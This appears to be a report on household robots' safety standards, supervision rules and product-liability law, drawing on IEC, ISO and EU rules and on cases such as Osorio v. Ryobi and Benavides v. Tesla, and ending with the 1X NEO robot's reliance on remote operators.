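An appliance that runs unattended also has to handle power interruptions. The IEC's 2006 amendment added a test for appliances that depend on a programmable chip, unless restarting partway through a cycle would be harmless. The tester lowers the supply voltage until the appliance stops responding, lowers it by about another 10%, waits a minute and then restores full voltage. The appliance must either continue from exactly where it stopped or stay off until someone restarts it by hand.

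A washing machine that has stopped partway through can either carry on from the same point or wait for a person, because the clothes are still in the drum. Carrying on could be dangerous with a robot. If it stopped while pouring boiling water, someone might move the cup before it resumes, or put a hand where the cup had been. Waiting for a person is safer, provided the robot can put the kettle down first.

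The October 2025 amendment is more useful to robot makers for its software provisions. IEC now distinguishes safety-related software from software that only makes the appliance work, and defines ways to keep them separate. A designer can run them on separate microprocessors, or on one microprocessor with separate routines, dedicated memory and checks on timing and errors.

A robot could be designed along these lines, with the vision-language-action model on one computer and the program that limits speed and grip force on another, so that a mistake by the model could not corrupt the limits. But this separation would not prevent unsafe actions that stay within the limits, such as gently placing a plastic bowl on a hot burner.

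### Starting an oven from the office

When IEC set its conditions for remote operation in 2006, its examples of appliances that can run remotely without hazard included the motors that drive gates and rolling shutters. These examples seem odd given the American deaths under garage doors, although separate IEC standards cover the risk of such doors trapping people.

In August 2024, IEC published a new edition of its standard for electric cookers, with specific requirements for the remote operation of ovens and for induction cooktops that control their own cooking. It also added remote-operation requirements to its washing-machine standard that year.

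The cooker standard's term for a cooktop of this kind is "automatic regulation system". Sensors, which can be wireless, measure conditions in the pan, and the cooktop adjusts itself to hold a target such as a temperature. If a user can start or change the process over a communications link, the system counts as remote and separate rules apply. IEC's guidance on applying remote operation to induction cooktops is in a non-binding annex.

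Whether someone must be present depends largely on what counts as remote operation. Changing the display's brightness from another room does not count, because it does not affect the heat. IEC explains that sending a new target temperature does not count either, if someone then has to confirm the change by hand at the cooktop. A cook can therefore choose a recipe from the sofa, as long as they press a button at the cooktop before the heat changes.

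That button guarantees that a person is at the cooktop when the heat changes, so they have a chance to notice a cloth on the burner or an empty pan. But they could then leave, and oil on a high setting can catch fire in six to ten minutes. A robot weakens the safeguard further, since it could press the button itself. The IEC almost certainly had a person in mind when it required manual confirmation, but a cooktop that only detects touch can't distinguish a robot's touch from a person's.

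Ovens are better suited to remote starting than cooktops, as the IEC's definitions of normal operation show. Testers run an oven empty with the door shut, typically at 240°C, or 220°C if it has a fan. For most electric cooktops other than induction ones, they boil water in a covered pan and add more as the level drops. Normal operation of these cooktops therefore includes someone refilling the pan, whereas an oven needs no such attention. Starting an oven remotely could still be dangerous if someone has left something inside, such as a plastic tray.

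Remote control could also let strangers operate an appliance. According to IEC (2020), the 2020 edition of the general standard introduced cybersecurity requirements to guard against unauthorised access and the effects of failed transmissions over public networks. These requirements matter more for a robot than for an oven, because someone who hacked a robot could use it to turn on any appliance in the house, including those with no internet connection.

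### Japan's air conditioners

Japan was slower to accept remote starting. In 2012 Panasonic was about to sell air conditioners that owners could control from outside the home with a smartphone. The technical rules under Japan's electrical appliance safety law allowed certain remotely controlled appliances to be turned on only by their own switch or controller, unless turning them on another way posed no danger. It was unclear whether the rules allowed an owner to start an air conditioner by phone from outside the home. Panasonic withheld the remote start, but owners could still switch the air conditioner off by phone.

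The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry revised its interpretation of the rules in 2013 to allow remote starting under conditions much like the IEC's. For example, a person at the appliance had to be able to override the remote command, and the appliance had to remain safe if the connection was lost.

Treating "on" and "off" differently was reasonable for an air conditioner, because turning it on from a distance could harm someone or start a fire if something was wrong in the room, while turning it off was nearly always safe. A phone app for a robot can't rely on this difference, because stopping the robot may be dangerous when it is carrying a pan of hot oil. The app might need a button that makes the robot put things down safely before it stops.

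### People who need supervision

Some rules require someone to supervise the user rather than the machine. The IEC's 2006 amendment required manufacturers to state in their instructions that an appliance was not intended for people with reduced physical, sensory or mental capabilities, or too little experience, unless someone responsible for their safety had supervised or instructed them. The instructions also had to say that children should be supervised to keep them from playing with the appliance.

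A robot that takes spoken orders makes children's access to a cooker harder to manage. A seven-year-old who can't reach the cooker can still ask the robot to make chips. A parent may have forbidden the child to use the cooker without thinking to forbid asking the robot. Unlike a cooker, the robot would need to identify who was speaking and check what that person was allowed to request.

American nursing homes have a more practical solution for people who can't be left alone with a cooker. The 2012 edition of NFPA's Life Safety Code, which federal health officials apply to nursing homes receiving Medicare or Medicaid money, allows a kitchen to open onto a corridor if it serves no more than 30 people and meets other conditions. The cooker must have a switch that is locked or in a restricted place, and staff must use it to turn the cooker off whenever they are not supervising the kitchen. A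 timer on the switch must also turn the cooker off after two hours at most, whether or not staff act.

The locked switch protects residents much better than a notice telling them not to cook alone, because a resident with dementia may forget the notice but still can't turn on the burner. The timer shuts off the cooker if staff forget to. An oil fire can start long before the two hours are up, so the code also bans deep-fat frying and requires a fire-suppression system above the cooker.

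A household robot could have a similar switch, which an adult would have to turn on at home before the robot could use the cooker. The permission would expire automatically, and the owner couldn't renew it by phone while away. This would be simple to build and test because it wouldn't depend on the robot recognising danger. But as with the nursing-home switch, an adult could turn it on and then fall asleep.

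### Two unfinished robot standards

Two international standards for household robots are being written, and neither had been published by mid-2026. One is from IEC and grew out of its appliance standards. The other, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), revises its 2014 standard for personal care robots.

IEC's version will be numbered IEC 63682. IEC's original proposal said that manually operated appliances were increasingly gaining "various degrees of autonomy" and that a standard was needed to keep them safe. Work began in January 2024, according to *Robots for household and similar use* (2026), the project page of DIN, the German standards body. The page describes the draft as covering reasonably foreseeable hazards from robotic technology in household appliances used indoors.

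The free descriptions of the draft don't show whether it separates attended robots from unattended ones, and the full text is not free. BSI's *Robots for household and similar use* (2026) lists a British version dated 23 January 2026. The German edition followed on 15 May, with objections due by 15 July. Its publisher, VDE, offers no preview in *Robots for household and similar use* (2026), but DIN sells the 74-page text in German and English for €41.67.

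ISO's *Robotics* (2024), a draft revision that national standards bodies voted on between August and November 2024, covers stationary, mobile and wearable service robots for personal and professional use. It excludes toys, flying robots, medical devices, anything that travels faster than 20 km/h, and the cleaning robots and mowers that have their own standards. According to ISO, the revision had become a final draft and was in the approval phase by June 2026.

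Under the 2024 draft, the maker should address most hazards by first designing them out, then adding safeguards for what remains, then warning the user, and then checking that the measures work. Putting warnings after design and safeguards fits the evidence that people often ignore warnings.

The draft has a clause headed "Autonomous decisions and actions", and others on autonomous, semi-autonomous, manual and maintenance modes. These clauses are the most likely to determine when a person must be present. ISO's free preview shows their headings but not their text, so the public can't yet see whether the draft requires anyone to be near a robot in autonomous mode.

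The headings do show that a maker is supposed to decide how reliable a safety control must be by considering how severe the harm could be, how likely it is, and whether people could avoid it. In machine safety, avoiding harm usually means seeing the machine coming and stepping aside. An alert adult can do that when a robot arm moves slowly, but someone asleep upstairs can't avoid a kitchen fire that way. A control that prevents fires therefore ought to meet a stricter requirement when it has to work at night.

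It is also unclear how far the standard will apply to fire in an empty home. ISO limits the draft "primarily to human safety". A robot could burn down a detached house while the family was on holiday and hurt no one, so a maker who looked only at injuries might rate that hazard too low.

### Which standard would a chore robot fall under?

A humanoid that cooks and folds laundry could plausibly come under either standard. IEC's original proposal excluded robots covered by ISO's standard. ISO's draft excludes specific kinds of cleaning robot but covers a robot with several uses if any one of them is within its scope. A general-purpose humanoid would therefore fall under ISO's standard, and a cooktop with a built-in stirring arm would fall under IEC's. The short public description of IEC's 2026 draft no longer lists the exclusions, so this division may have changed.

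The choice matters because the two committees have experience with different hazards. IEC's appliance committee has dealt for decades with overheating, faulty thermostats and owners who leave things running, while ISO's robot committee has mostly worked on collisions, stability and contact between people and machines. A robot at a cooker needs protection against both kinds of hazard, and a maker who follows only one standard might neglect the hazards covered by the other.

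Buyers could easily mistake two other documents for safety standards or expect too much from them. IEC's *Performance evaluation methods of robots for household and similar use* (2025) gives tests for wheeled or tracked robots up to 1.75 m tall that move at no more than 1.5 m/s. It explicitly excludes safety and sets no minimum performance, so a robot could do well in its tests and still be unsafe to leave alone. ISO's *Robotics* (2026) is an early working draft of safety requirements shared by industrial and service robots. It defines an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts their access, and service robots as ones that people of any age or ability may use. An employer can decide who comes near a factory robot, but visitors and toddlers can walk up to a home robot at any time.

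### Does the ISO revision go far enough?

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) that the revision has no binding criteria, test methods or means of enforcement for the hazards that arise between people and robots. He acknowledges that it recognises hazards such as unpredictable behaviour and wrong autonomous decisions.

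His main reason is that the robot changes what people do, and what they do changes what the robot perceives and does next. Testing the robot by itself will therefore miss some of the danger. The simulator study of partly automated driving supports him, because a test of the car alone would not have shown how poorly its drivers stepped in when it failed.

A manufacturer could restrict its robot to conditions it has tested, such as tidy rooms and healthy adults. Lee argues that such a robot would hardly be a domestic humanoid, because homes normally contain children, older people, pets and clutter. He is right about a robot sold to do everything, but a manufacturer can restrict the robot's tasks instead of the homes it works in. A robot that isn't allowed to touch the cooker is less useful, but it could still fold laundry in a cluttered house full of pets.

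Lee also objects that the people most affected, especially older adults, are not systematically represented in the groups writing the standard. He considers decisions about whose way of walking counts as normal and how much risk is acceptable to be value judgements as well as engineering ones. ISO's draft partly acknowledges the problem in a footnote to its list of supporting standards, which says that makers must consider whether some of the measurements suit the robot's intended users, especially elderly people and children. The footnote cautions makers about existing data but doesn't supply better data.

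His complaint about enforcement is less serious than the one about test methods, because voluntary standards normally leave enforcement to others. The American cooktop test is detailed enough that two laboratories should reach the same verdict. ISO's draft has a subclause on checking autonomous decisions, but unless the final version contains a comparably specific test, two makers could both claim to comply after doing very different checks.

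Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard (2021) had earlier found gaps in the 2014 edition too. In *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces*, they called for a new standard for robots that move among the public. A home is more private than a shopping centre, but some of the same people use both.

### The United States and China

American makers can use UL 3300, a standard for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. Like most American product standards, it is voluntary. No federal rule comparable to those for mowers and garage doors sets when the owner of a household robot must be present. The Consumer Product Safety Commission could still act against a robot that proved dangerous, but usually only after the robots were in people's homes.

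In February 2026, a standards committee under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a standard system for humanoid robots and embodied AI. Its six parts cover matters such as components, complete robots, applications, and safety and ethics. The system is an overall plan for the standards China intends to write, so it does not itself determine whether a robot may cook while the family is out. It could still have a large influence abroad, since many household robots will probably be made in China.

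### Europe's remote supervisor

The European Union has the most explicit rule on supervising autonomous machines. Its Machinery Regulation, which was adopted in 2023 and applies from January 2027, introduces a "supervisory function" for mobile machines that can work autonomously. This function lets a person elsewhere receive information and alerts from the machine and give it a few commands. That person is on call and doesn't have to watch all the time.

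The regulation allows the supervisor only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisor may do these things only when they can see the area where the machine is moving and working, directly or through a camera, and when its protective devices are operating. The machine must alert the supervisor to dangerous situations that need their intervention. Where the supervisory function is required, the machine must not be able to run without it.

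This is a sensible model for a tractor in a field. For a robot in a kitchen, it would help with problems that can wait, such as the robot getting stuck in a doorway. But a supervisor alerted to smoking oil might have only a minute or two to act, and none of their permitted commands would turn off the burner.

Most chore robots for private homes will probably be exempt from the rule anyway. The regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if they fall under the EU's laws on low-voltage electrical equipment or radio equipment. A robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment. The European Commission's guidance on the previous machinery law describes household appliances as equipment for housekeeping, such as washing, cleaning and cooking, a description that fits these robots.

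Some evidence points the other way. ISO's draft for service robots has an annex matching its clauses to the Machinery Regulation's requirements, so ISO clearly expects at least some of the robots to count as machinery. These may be mainly professional robots, or personal ones that do something other than housework. A maker who sold the same humanoid to families and hotels would probably have to meet the Machinery Regulation for the hotel version. The hotel's robot would then be required to have a supervisory function, although the hotel has staff on duty all night, while the family's robot might not be, even when the family is asleep upstairs.

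The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes a broader duty of human oversight. Makers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, and can intervene or stop them. This duty doesn't require anyone to be in the room.

Whether a household robot counts as high-risk depends partly on which product law covers it. Under the Act as adopted, AI in a product is high-risk if it is the product itself or a safety component of it, and the relevant product law requires an outside body to assess the product. Machinery that relies on self-learning AI for its safety functions needs such an assessment, but makers of radio equipment can generally assess electrical safety themselves. So the AI in a chore robot that is legally a household appliance with Wi-Fi may well fall outside the high-risk category, even if the robot uses a gas cooker.

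The Act would put little responsibility on the family in either case. Organisations that use high-risk AI must assign competent people to oversee it, but people using AI in a personal, non-professional way do not have this duty, so the Act would not require a robot's owner to stay at home while it worked.

None of this applies to robots yet. The Act's high-risk duties for AI built into regulated products were originally due to begin in August 2027, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as August 2028.

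## When is the maker liable for harm done while nobody was watching?

If no rule requires an owner to stay near a household robot, a court may have to decide after an accident who should have been watching. Suppose a robot whose manual says "supervise at all times" is frying chicken while its owner is at work. It takes the chicken out of the pan, leaves the burner on high and goes to fold laundry. A few minutes later the oil ignites, and the fire destroys the kitchen and damages the flat next door.

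In the United States, claims like this come under state law, which varies. Most states apply some form of strict liability, which means the person suing has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If the robot in this example matches its maker's plans exactly, the owner and the neighbour would have to argue that its design was defective or its warnings were inadequate.

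### How a court judges a design

*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), from a case about Tesla's Autopilot, sets out Florida's two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used as intended or in a way the maker could reasonably foresee. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

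The consumer-expectation test depends heavily on what people believe the product can do. Buyers don't expect a frying pan to turn off the burner, but if a maker's advertisements show a robot cooking in an empty kitchen, an ordinary buyer would probably expect the robot to turn the burner off when it finishes.

Weighing risk against utility takes more evidence. In Massachusetts, the jury considers how serious and how likely the danger is, whether a safer design is mechanically feasible, what that design would cost, and what drawbacks it would have for the product and the buyer. Maryland's list also includes whether the user could have avoided the danger by being careful, and whether the maker could spread the loss through its prices or insurance.

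States disagree about whether the plaintiff must present an alternative design. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, which courts can adopt or ignore. Section 2(b) of its 1998 Restatement (Third) on products liability requires most plaintiffs to show that a reasonable, safer design was available when the maker sold the product. *Restatement Third, Torts*, a commentary on the document, calls this by far the Restatement's most controversial provision. Florida's highest court has declined to require this proof. Massachusetts courts once upheld a verdict against a snowmobile maker even though the snowmobile itself was the only evidence of the defect.

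Where a plaintiff must propose a safer design, they also need evidence that it was feasible. In *Troja v. Black & Decker Manufacturing Co*, a 1985 Maryland case, a man who had cut off his thumb argued that his saw should have been designed not to run without its guide fence. He lost because he had no adequate evidence that anyone could have built such a saw at a reasonable cost when his was made. An owner who argued that a robot should not cook in an empty house would need an engineer to show how the robot could detect that nobody was home.

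No state requires products to be perfectly safe. Florida courts have repeatedly said that a manufacturer is not liable for every accident involving its products, and that a design can be lawful without being the safest one possible.

### A saw that could have stopped itself

Carlos Osorio was cutting wood for a flooring contractor in 2005 when his left hand slipped into the blade of a Ryobi table saw. His employer had bought the saw for $179. Osorio's lawyers argued that the saw should have had SawStop, a system that immediately stops the blade and pulls it down into the saw when it detects contact with flesh. SawStop's inventor, Stephen Gass, had shown the system to Ryobi in 2000.

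The jury awarded Osorio $1.5 million, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict. In *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc*, Judge Torruella (2011) describes a substantial dispute over the alternative design. Gass testified that his system would add less than $150 to the price, but that could still have raised this saw's price by more than 80%. He admitted that the system could trigger by mistake, especially in wet or pressure-treated wood. The two sides also disagreed about whether such a small saw could absorb the force of stopping the blade.

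Ryobi argued that these drawbacks should have ended the case, because a heavier and more expensive saw was not a real alternative to a cheap, portable one. Torruella disagreed, reasoning that cost and weight were factors for the jury to balance and that Osorio did not have to prove the safer saw was better in every respect.

No major manufacturer had adopted SawStop, but that didn't help Ryobi, since the law does not excuse a design merely because competitors use it too. Osorio alleged that the manufacturers had held back because they all understood that once one adopted the system, the rest would be more exposed to lawsuits. American range manufacturers had a similar reason not to go first.

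Ryobi objected more broadly that Osorio was really attacking every cheap benchtop saw. Courts generally refuse to condemn a whole type of product. An earlier court had refused to hold Volkswagen liable for selling a microbus that protected people less well in a crash than an ordinary car, because the features that made it less safe also made it useful. Torruella found that Osorio's case was different because Osorio had offered a specific alternative, which both sides had argued about in detail.

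A robot maker could also use the microbus argument against a demand for constant supervision, since a robot that needs someone in the kitchen is arguably a different product from one that has dinner ready when the owner gets home. The argument would be much weaker against a demand for a shutoff, because a robot that turns off the burner before it walks away is the same product with a fault removed.

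Osorio had removed the fence that guides the wood and was not using the blade guard. The jury found him 35% at fault but did not reduce his award, because it also found that Ryobi had broken the implied warranty that its saw was fit for ordinary use. In Massachusetts, a user's carelessness does not reduce damages for that kind of claim.

### When a warning protects the maker

Wilson Hood lost his lawsuit against Ryobi over injuries from a mitre saw whose guards he had removed. The guards on the new saw kept the blade from passing all the way through a piece of wood, so he took off the blade, undid four screws, removed the guards and put the blade back. About twenty minutes later the blade flew off, partly amputating his thumb and cutting his leg.

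In *Hood v. Ryobi America Corporation*, Chief Judge Wilkinson (1999) counted at least seven warnings on a saw and in its manual against using it without the guards. Hood had read the manual and most of the labels. He said he thought the guards were only meant to keep fingers and clothing away from the blade, and that Ryobi should have warned him that the blade could come off. Wilkinson replied that a label listing every possible accident would be too long for anyone to read. Under Maryland law, a maker does not have to foresee that a buyer will disregard a clear safety warning, and Hood's own alteration of the saw had caused his injury.

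Osorio's and Hood's cases differ partly because Massachusetts and Maryland law differ, and partly because the plaintiffs proposed different alternatives. SawStop could have saved Osorio's hand even with the guard off, whereas Hood was in effect asking for a saw that worked just as well without its safety equipment. A robot owner who sues will do better by proposing a control that still works when people are careless.

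A much vaguer warning did not protect Sears. In 1985, Joseph Klein was cutting a series of long boards on a radial arm saw, which he left running between cuts while he walked about 18 feet (5.5 m) to fetch the next board. After returning to the saw, he was looking behind him to position a board when the blade cut off four of his fingers. His saw had no lower blade guard, although Sears sold a larger model with one.

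Sears relied on the saw's instructions, which said "never leave tool running unattended". The trial judge ruled for Sears after hearing only Klein's testimony, but a Maryland appeals court reversed that decision. Bloom (1992) explains in *Klein v. Sears, Roebuck and Co* that it was unclear what the instructions required. Klein did not think he had left the saw unattended when he crossed the garage, and an expert was ready to testify that tradesmen do not usually switch off a saw between repeated cuts. A jury would therefore have to decide what the instructions required.

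The instruction "supervise at all times" has the same weakness. It doesn't tell an owner whether to stay in the kitchen, look in every ten minutes or watch through the robot's camera. If it covers folding towels as well as frying, owners will also learn that ignoring it is usually harmless.

Specific warnings have protected makers in household fire cases. In *Simpson v. Standard Container Company*, a 1987 Maryland case that Bloom recounts, two four-year-olds opened a can of petrol in a basement and the vapour ignited, killing one and badly burning the other. The families argued that the can should have had a child-proof cap. They lost because the can carried warnings to keep it away from children and out of living space. In 2012, a federal appeals court ruled for the maker of a portable propane heater after a Florida woman used it indoors, against its warnings, and her house caught fire.

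The petrol-can decision rests on comment j of the older Second Restatement, under which a product that is safe if people follow its warning is not defective. Under comment l to section 2 of the Third Restatement, however, a maker that can reasonably design out a risk should do so rather than warn about it and leave much of the risk in place. According to the comment, warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". *Remove Child Before Washing*, an article on warnings and design, describes the two comments as obviously in conflict.

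Comment l is more sensible, because people often lapse even when they know the warning. A "keep hands and feet away" label can't stop someone from slipping. Wilkinson accepted this even as he ruled against Hood, writing that "we are all afflicted with lapses of attention", but he distinguished such lapses from Hood's deliberate removal of the guards. By that reasoning, an owner who falls asleep while the robot cooks has a better claim than one who disables its alarm.

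### House fires and failed protection

Fire can destroy the part that would show what went wrong, which makes these cases hard to prove. In *Weisgram v. Marley Co.*, a family blamed an electric baseboard heater for a fire that killed a woman at home in North Dakota in 1993. Their experts argued that the heater had run out of control after its thermostat and high-temperature cut-off both failed. The jury believed them, but an appeals court rejected the expert testimony as speculation and ruled for the maker. In 2000 the US Supreme Court held that the appeals court could do this without ordering a new trial.

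A plaintiff who can prove that a cut-off failed has an unusually strong claim, because the part's only purpose is to prevent this kind of accident. The Weisgram family lost because their experts could not reliably connect the fire to the fault, not because a warning excused the heater.

In *Laaperi v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1986), a federal appeals court upheld a jury's verdict against the maker and seller of a smoke detector for failing to warn that an electrical fire could disable it. The detector ran on mains electricity. A short circuit in Albin Laaperi's home started a fire and also cut the detector's power, so it never sounded, and three of his sons died. A robot that alerts its owner through the home's Wi-Fi could fail in the same way if a fire cuts power to the router.

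A robot will usually leave better evidence than a burnt heater because its video and logs may survive on the maker's servers, but the maker then controls that evidence. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the judge in the Autopilot case sanctioned Tesla after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

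### A car that let its driver look away

That case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, is the closest precedent for a machine whose maker tells the user to supervise it. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot had limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but he was pressing the accelerator and driving at 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV that Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside. The crash killed Benavides Leon and seriously injured Angulo.

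McGee admitted that he had not been looking and that he knew it was his job to drive safely. The car had detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot shut itself off and displayed a visual alert on a screen that McGee wasn't looking at. At that speed, the car was roughly 46 metres from the SUV.

At trial, the plaintiffs proposed three alternative designs: software that blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera that checked whether the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The software was the easiest to defend as feasible, because the car had GPS that could identify the type of road and General Motors already restricted its own system to suitable roads. Tesla answered that GM's system was hands-free and so needed stricter limits. Tesla's own manual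 said drivers should use Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, only on highways and limited-access roads, yet the car let McGee use it on a two-lane rural road.

Tesla argued that under industry guidance the driver alone decides when to use features such as Autosteer. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida pointed out that Tesla did not leave everything to the driver, since Autosteer would not work with a seatbelt unfastened or a door open. The company therefore already knew how to block unsafe use.

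The car had also recorded how badly McGee supervised it. In three months he had 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot locked him out for inattention. He could restore Autopilot by pulling over, shifting into Park and then back into Drive. One of the plaintiffs' experts suggested disabling Autosteer for a week after three lockouts. A robot maker may end up with similar records, such as months of cooking sessions in which the robot's cameras never detected anyone in the kitchen.

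Tesla argued that it did not need to warn drivers because everyone knows distracted driving is dangerous, and Florida does not require a company to warn of obvious dangers. The judge thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to prevent a crash. McGee had thought of the system as a "copilot" that would avoid collisions, and a reasonable person might not have known better. The judge regarded the messages on the car's screen as instructions rather than warnings because they told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but not that they could die if they didn't. The manual did mention death, but Stempel (2025), in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*, reports that the warning claim survived partly because drivers might have trouble finding that information in a manual on a touchscreen.

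This ruling only allowed a jury to hear the case. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, who was not a defendant, 67% responsible. Tesla's share of the roughly $129 million in compensation was $42.6 million. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that $19.5 million of this was for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million was for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim.

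The victims, Benavides and Angulo, had no duty to supervise the car, and this mattered a great deal. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most people who die in Autopilot crashes are the drivers. In most states, a driver with 67% of the blame would have received nothing. Tesla won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

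### Tesla's appeal

The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla took the case to the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The appeal was still pending in July 2026, when outside groups filed arguments supporting Tesla.

The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the Chamber filed with three other trade groups, makes the business case against the verdict. The groups argue that no car in 2019 would have prevented the crash and that ordinary buyers did not expect the missing features. Florida judges a design by what was technically possible when the maker built the product. Automatic braking for hazards outside the lane might also make a car brake for things that aren't there and cause a rear-end collision. Above all, the groups fear that a company that adds one safety feature will face lawsuits for leaving out others,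 and may decide not to add any.

The argument about braking is sound, because braking for a false alarm at high speed can hurt someone. But it is a weak response to the complaint about unsuitable roads, where McGee would have been driving an ordinary car if Autopilot had not started. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might still have reached for his phone. The jury had to decide whether he would probably have paid more attention without Autopilot, and its answer is supported by evidence that drivers watch the road less when a machine is steering.

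The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They argue that the trial judge failed to apply a limit in Florida law, according to Electrek. Three times Tesla's share of the compensation would be about $128 million. A Florida bill to restrict the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems failed in March 2026, though legislators can introduce it again.

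### Europe's new liability law

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Like the 1985 directive it replaces, it makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This standard resembles Florida's consumer-expectation test, and the injured person does not have to propose a better design.

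The directive explicitly treats software as a product, so a company that supplies a robot's control model can be liable alongside the company that builds the body. If a manufacturer outside the EU sells through an importer, the injured person can also claim against the importer, which matters for robots made in China.

Updates can make a manufacturer liable for defects that arise after sale. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software or updates under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. So if the maker's update in March caused the robot to leave burners on, the maker could not escape liability by proving that the robot was safe when sold in January. Courts must also consider how any ability to keep learning after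 sale affects the product.

Claims also become easier to prove. Someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses, if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

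A family like the Weisgrams would have had a better chance under these rules, but would still have needed some evidence that the heater was to blame. With a robot, a judge could order the maker to hand over the video and software logs.

The directive's introductory text agrees with comment l, stating that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. It also treats a machine user's lapse of concentration as foreseeable. Manufacturers still have some defences, such as showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A court can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault.

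### The pan left on the heat

The owner in the opening example would probably start with the shutoff. The robot had just used the burner, so a program separate from its main AI model could have checked that the knob was off before letting the robot leave the cooker. Temperature-limiting controls show that automatic protection against burning oil is practical, though these are built into the cooker, not the robot. The owner would add that the robot accepted an order to fry food when nobody was in the kitchen. The owner would also argue that "supervise at all times" is as vague as Sears's instruction to Klein and does not mention fire.

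The maker's best reply is that everyone knows not to leave frying oil alone. The owner read the manual and chose to go to work, which looks more like Hood's decision than a moment's inattention. The maker could also blame the cooker, which had no temperature-limiting control, and demand proof that a reliable burner check was feasible when it sold the robot. A robot that turned off burners by mistake might ruin meals, and on some gas cookers a half-turned knob could release unburnt gas.

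That last problem is real, but it is a reason to design the check well rather than omit it. If the advertising showed unattended cooking, the owner has the better argument about whether the danger was obvious. People know that leaving a pan unattended is dangerous, but the owner left it with a machine that the maker had presented as a cook. The comparison with Hood is also weak, because he had to take his saw apart, while the owner only had to send a message that the robot was designed to accept.

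The owner could still be found mostly at fault, and what the maker owes would then depend on who is suing. Suppose the owner and the neighbour each lost $300,000, and a jury put 33% of the blame on the maker and 67% on the owner. If the split worked as it did in *Benavides*, the neighbour would collect $99,000 from the maker and have to pursue the owner for the rest. In most states the owner would get nothing from the maker. Under the EU directive, the neighbour could claim the whole loss from the maker, because someone else's contribution to the accident does not reduce what the maker owes the victim. A court could reduce the owner's claim, possibly to nothing.

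A maker would be in a much stronger position if its robot refused to light a burner until someone pressed a button at the cooker, and asked for another press every few minutes. An owner who taped the button down would be doing roughly what Hood did with his screwdriver. Even then, a Massachusetts jury might ask why the robot had not turned off the burner itself.

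## What can household robots do now, and who watches them?

NEO, the best-known humanoid robot for private homes, could not have cooked the chicken dinner. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that it can't pick up anything hot, sharp or very heavy, according to Bernt Børnich, who runs the robot's Californian maker, 1X. eWeek's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Offers Home Chore Help* adds that NEO can't cook yet, although it can suggest recipes.

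A ban on handling hot objects removes a lot of danger, but a robot can still start a fire by putting a pan of cold oil or a tea towel on a burner. To rule out a kitchen fire, 1X would also have to keep NEO away from the cooker's controls. Owners can bar the robot from parts of the home, but if they bar it from the kitchen, it can't load the dishwasher.

### What NEO does by itself

1X opened orders for its NEO robot in October 2025, at $20,000 to buy or $499 a month to rent. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promised in *NEO Home Robot* that from the first day it would open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights at night. Owners could also ask it to fold laundry and tidy shelves. For a chore the robot can't do on its own, they can book a 1X "Expert" to guide it by teleoperation.

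1X's product page, *NEO*, describes the robot as autonomous by default and invites owners to schedule chores and come back to a cleaner home. Reporters have mostly not seen it work autonomously. When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried NEO in 2025, a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled it throughout. Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo* (2025) quotes her account that the robot nearly toppled over while closing the dishwasher and took two minutes to fold a shirt.

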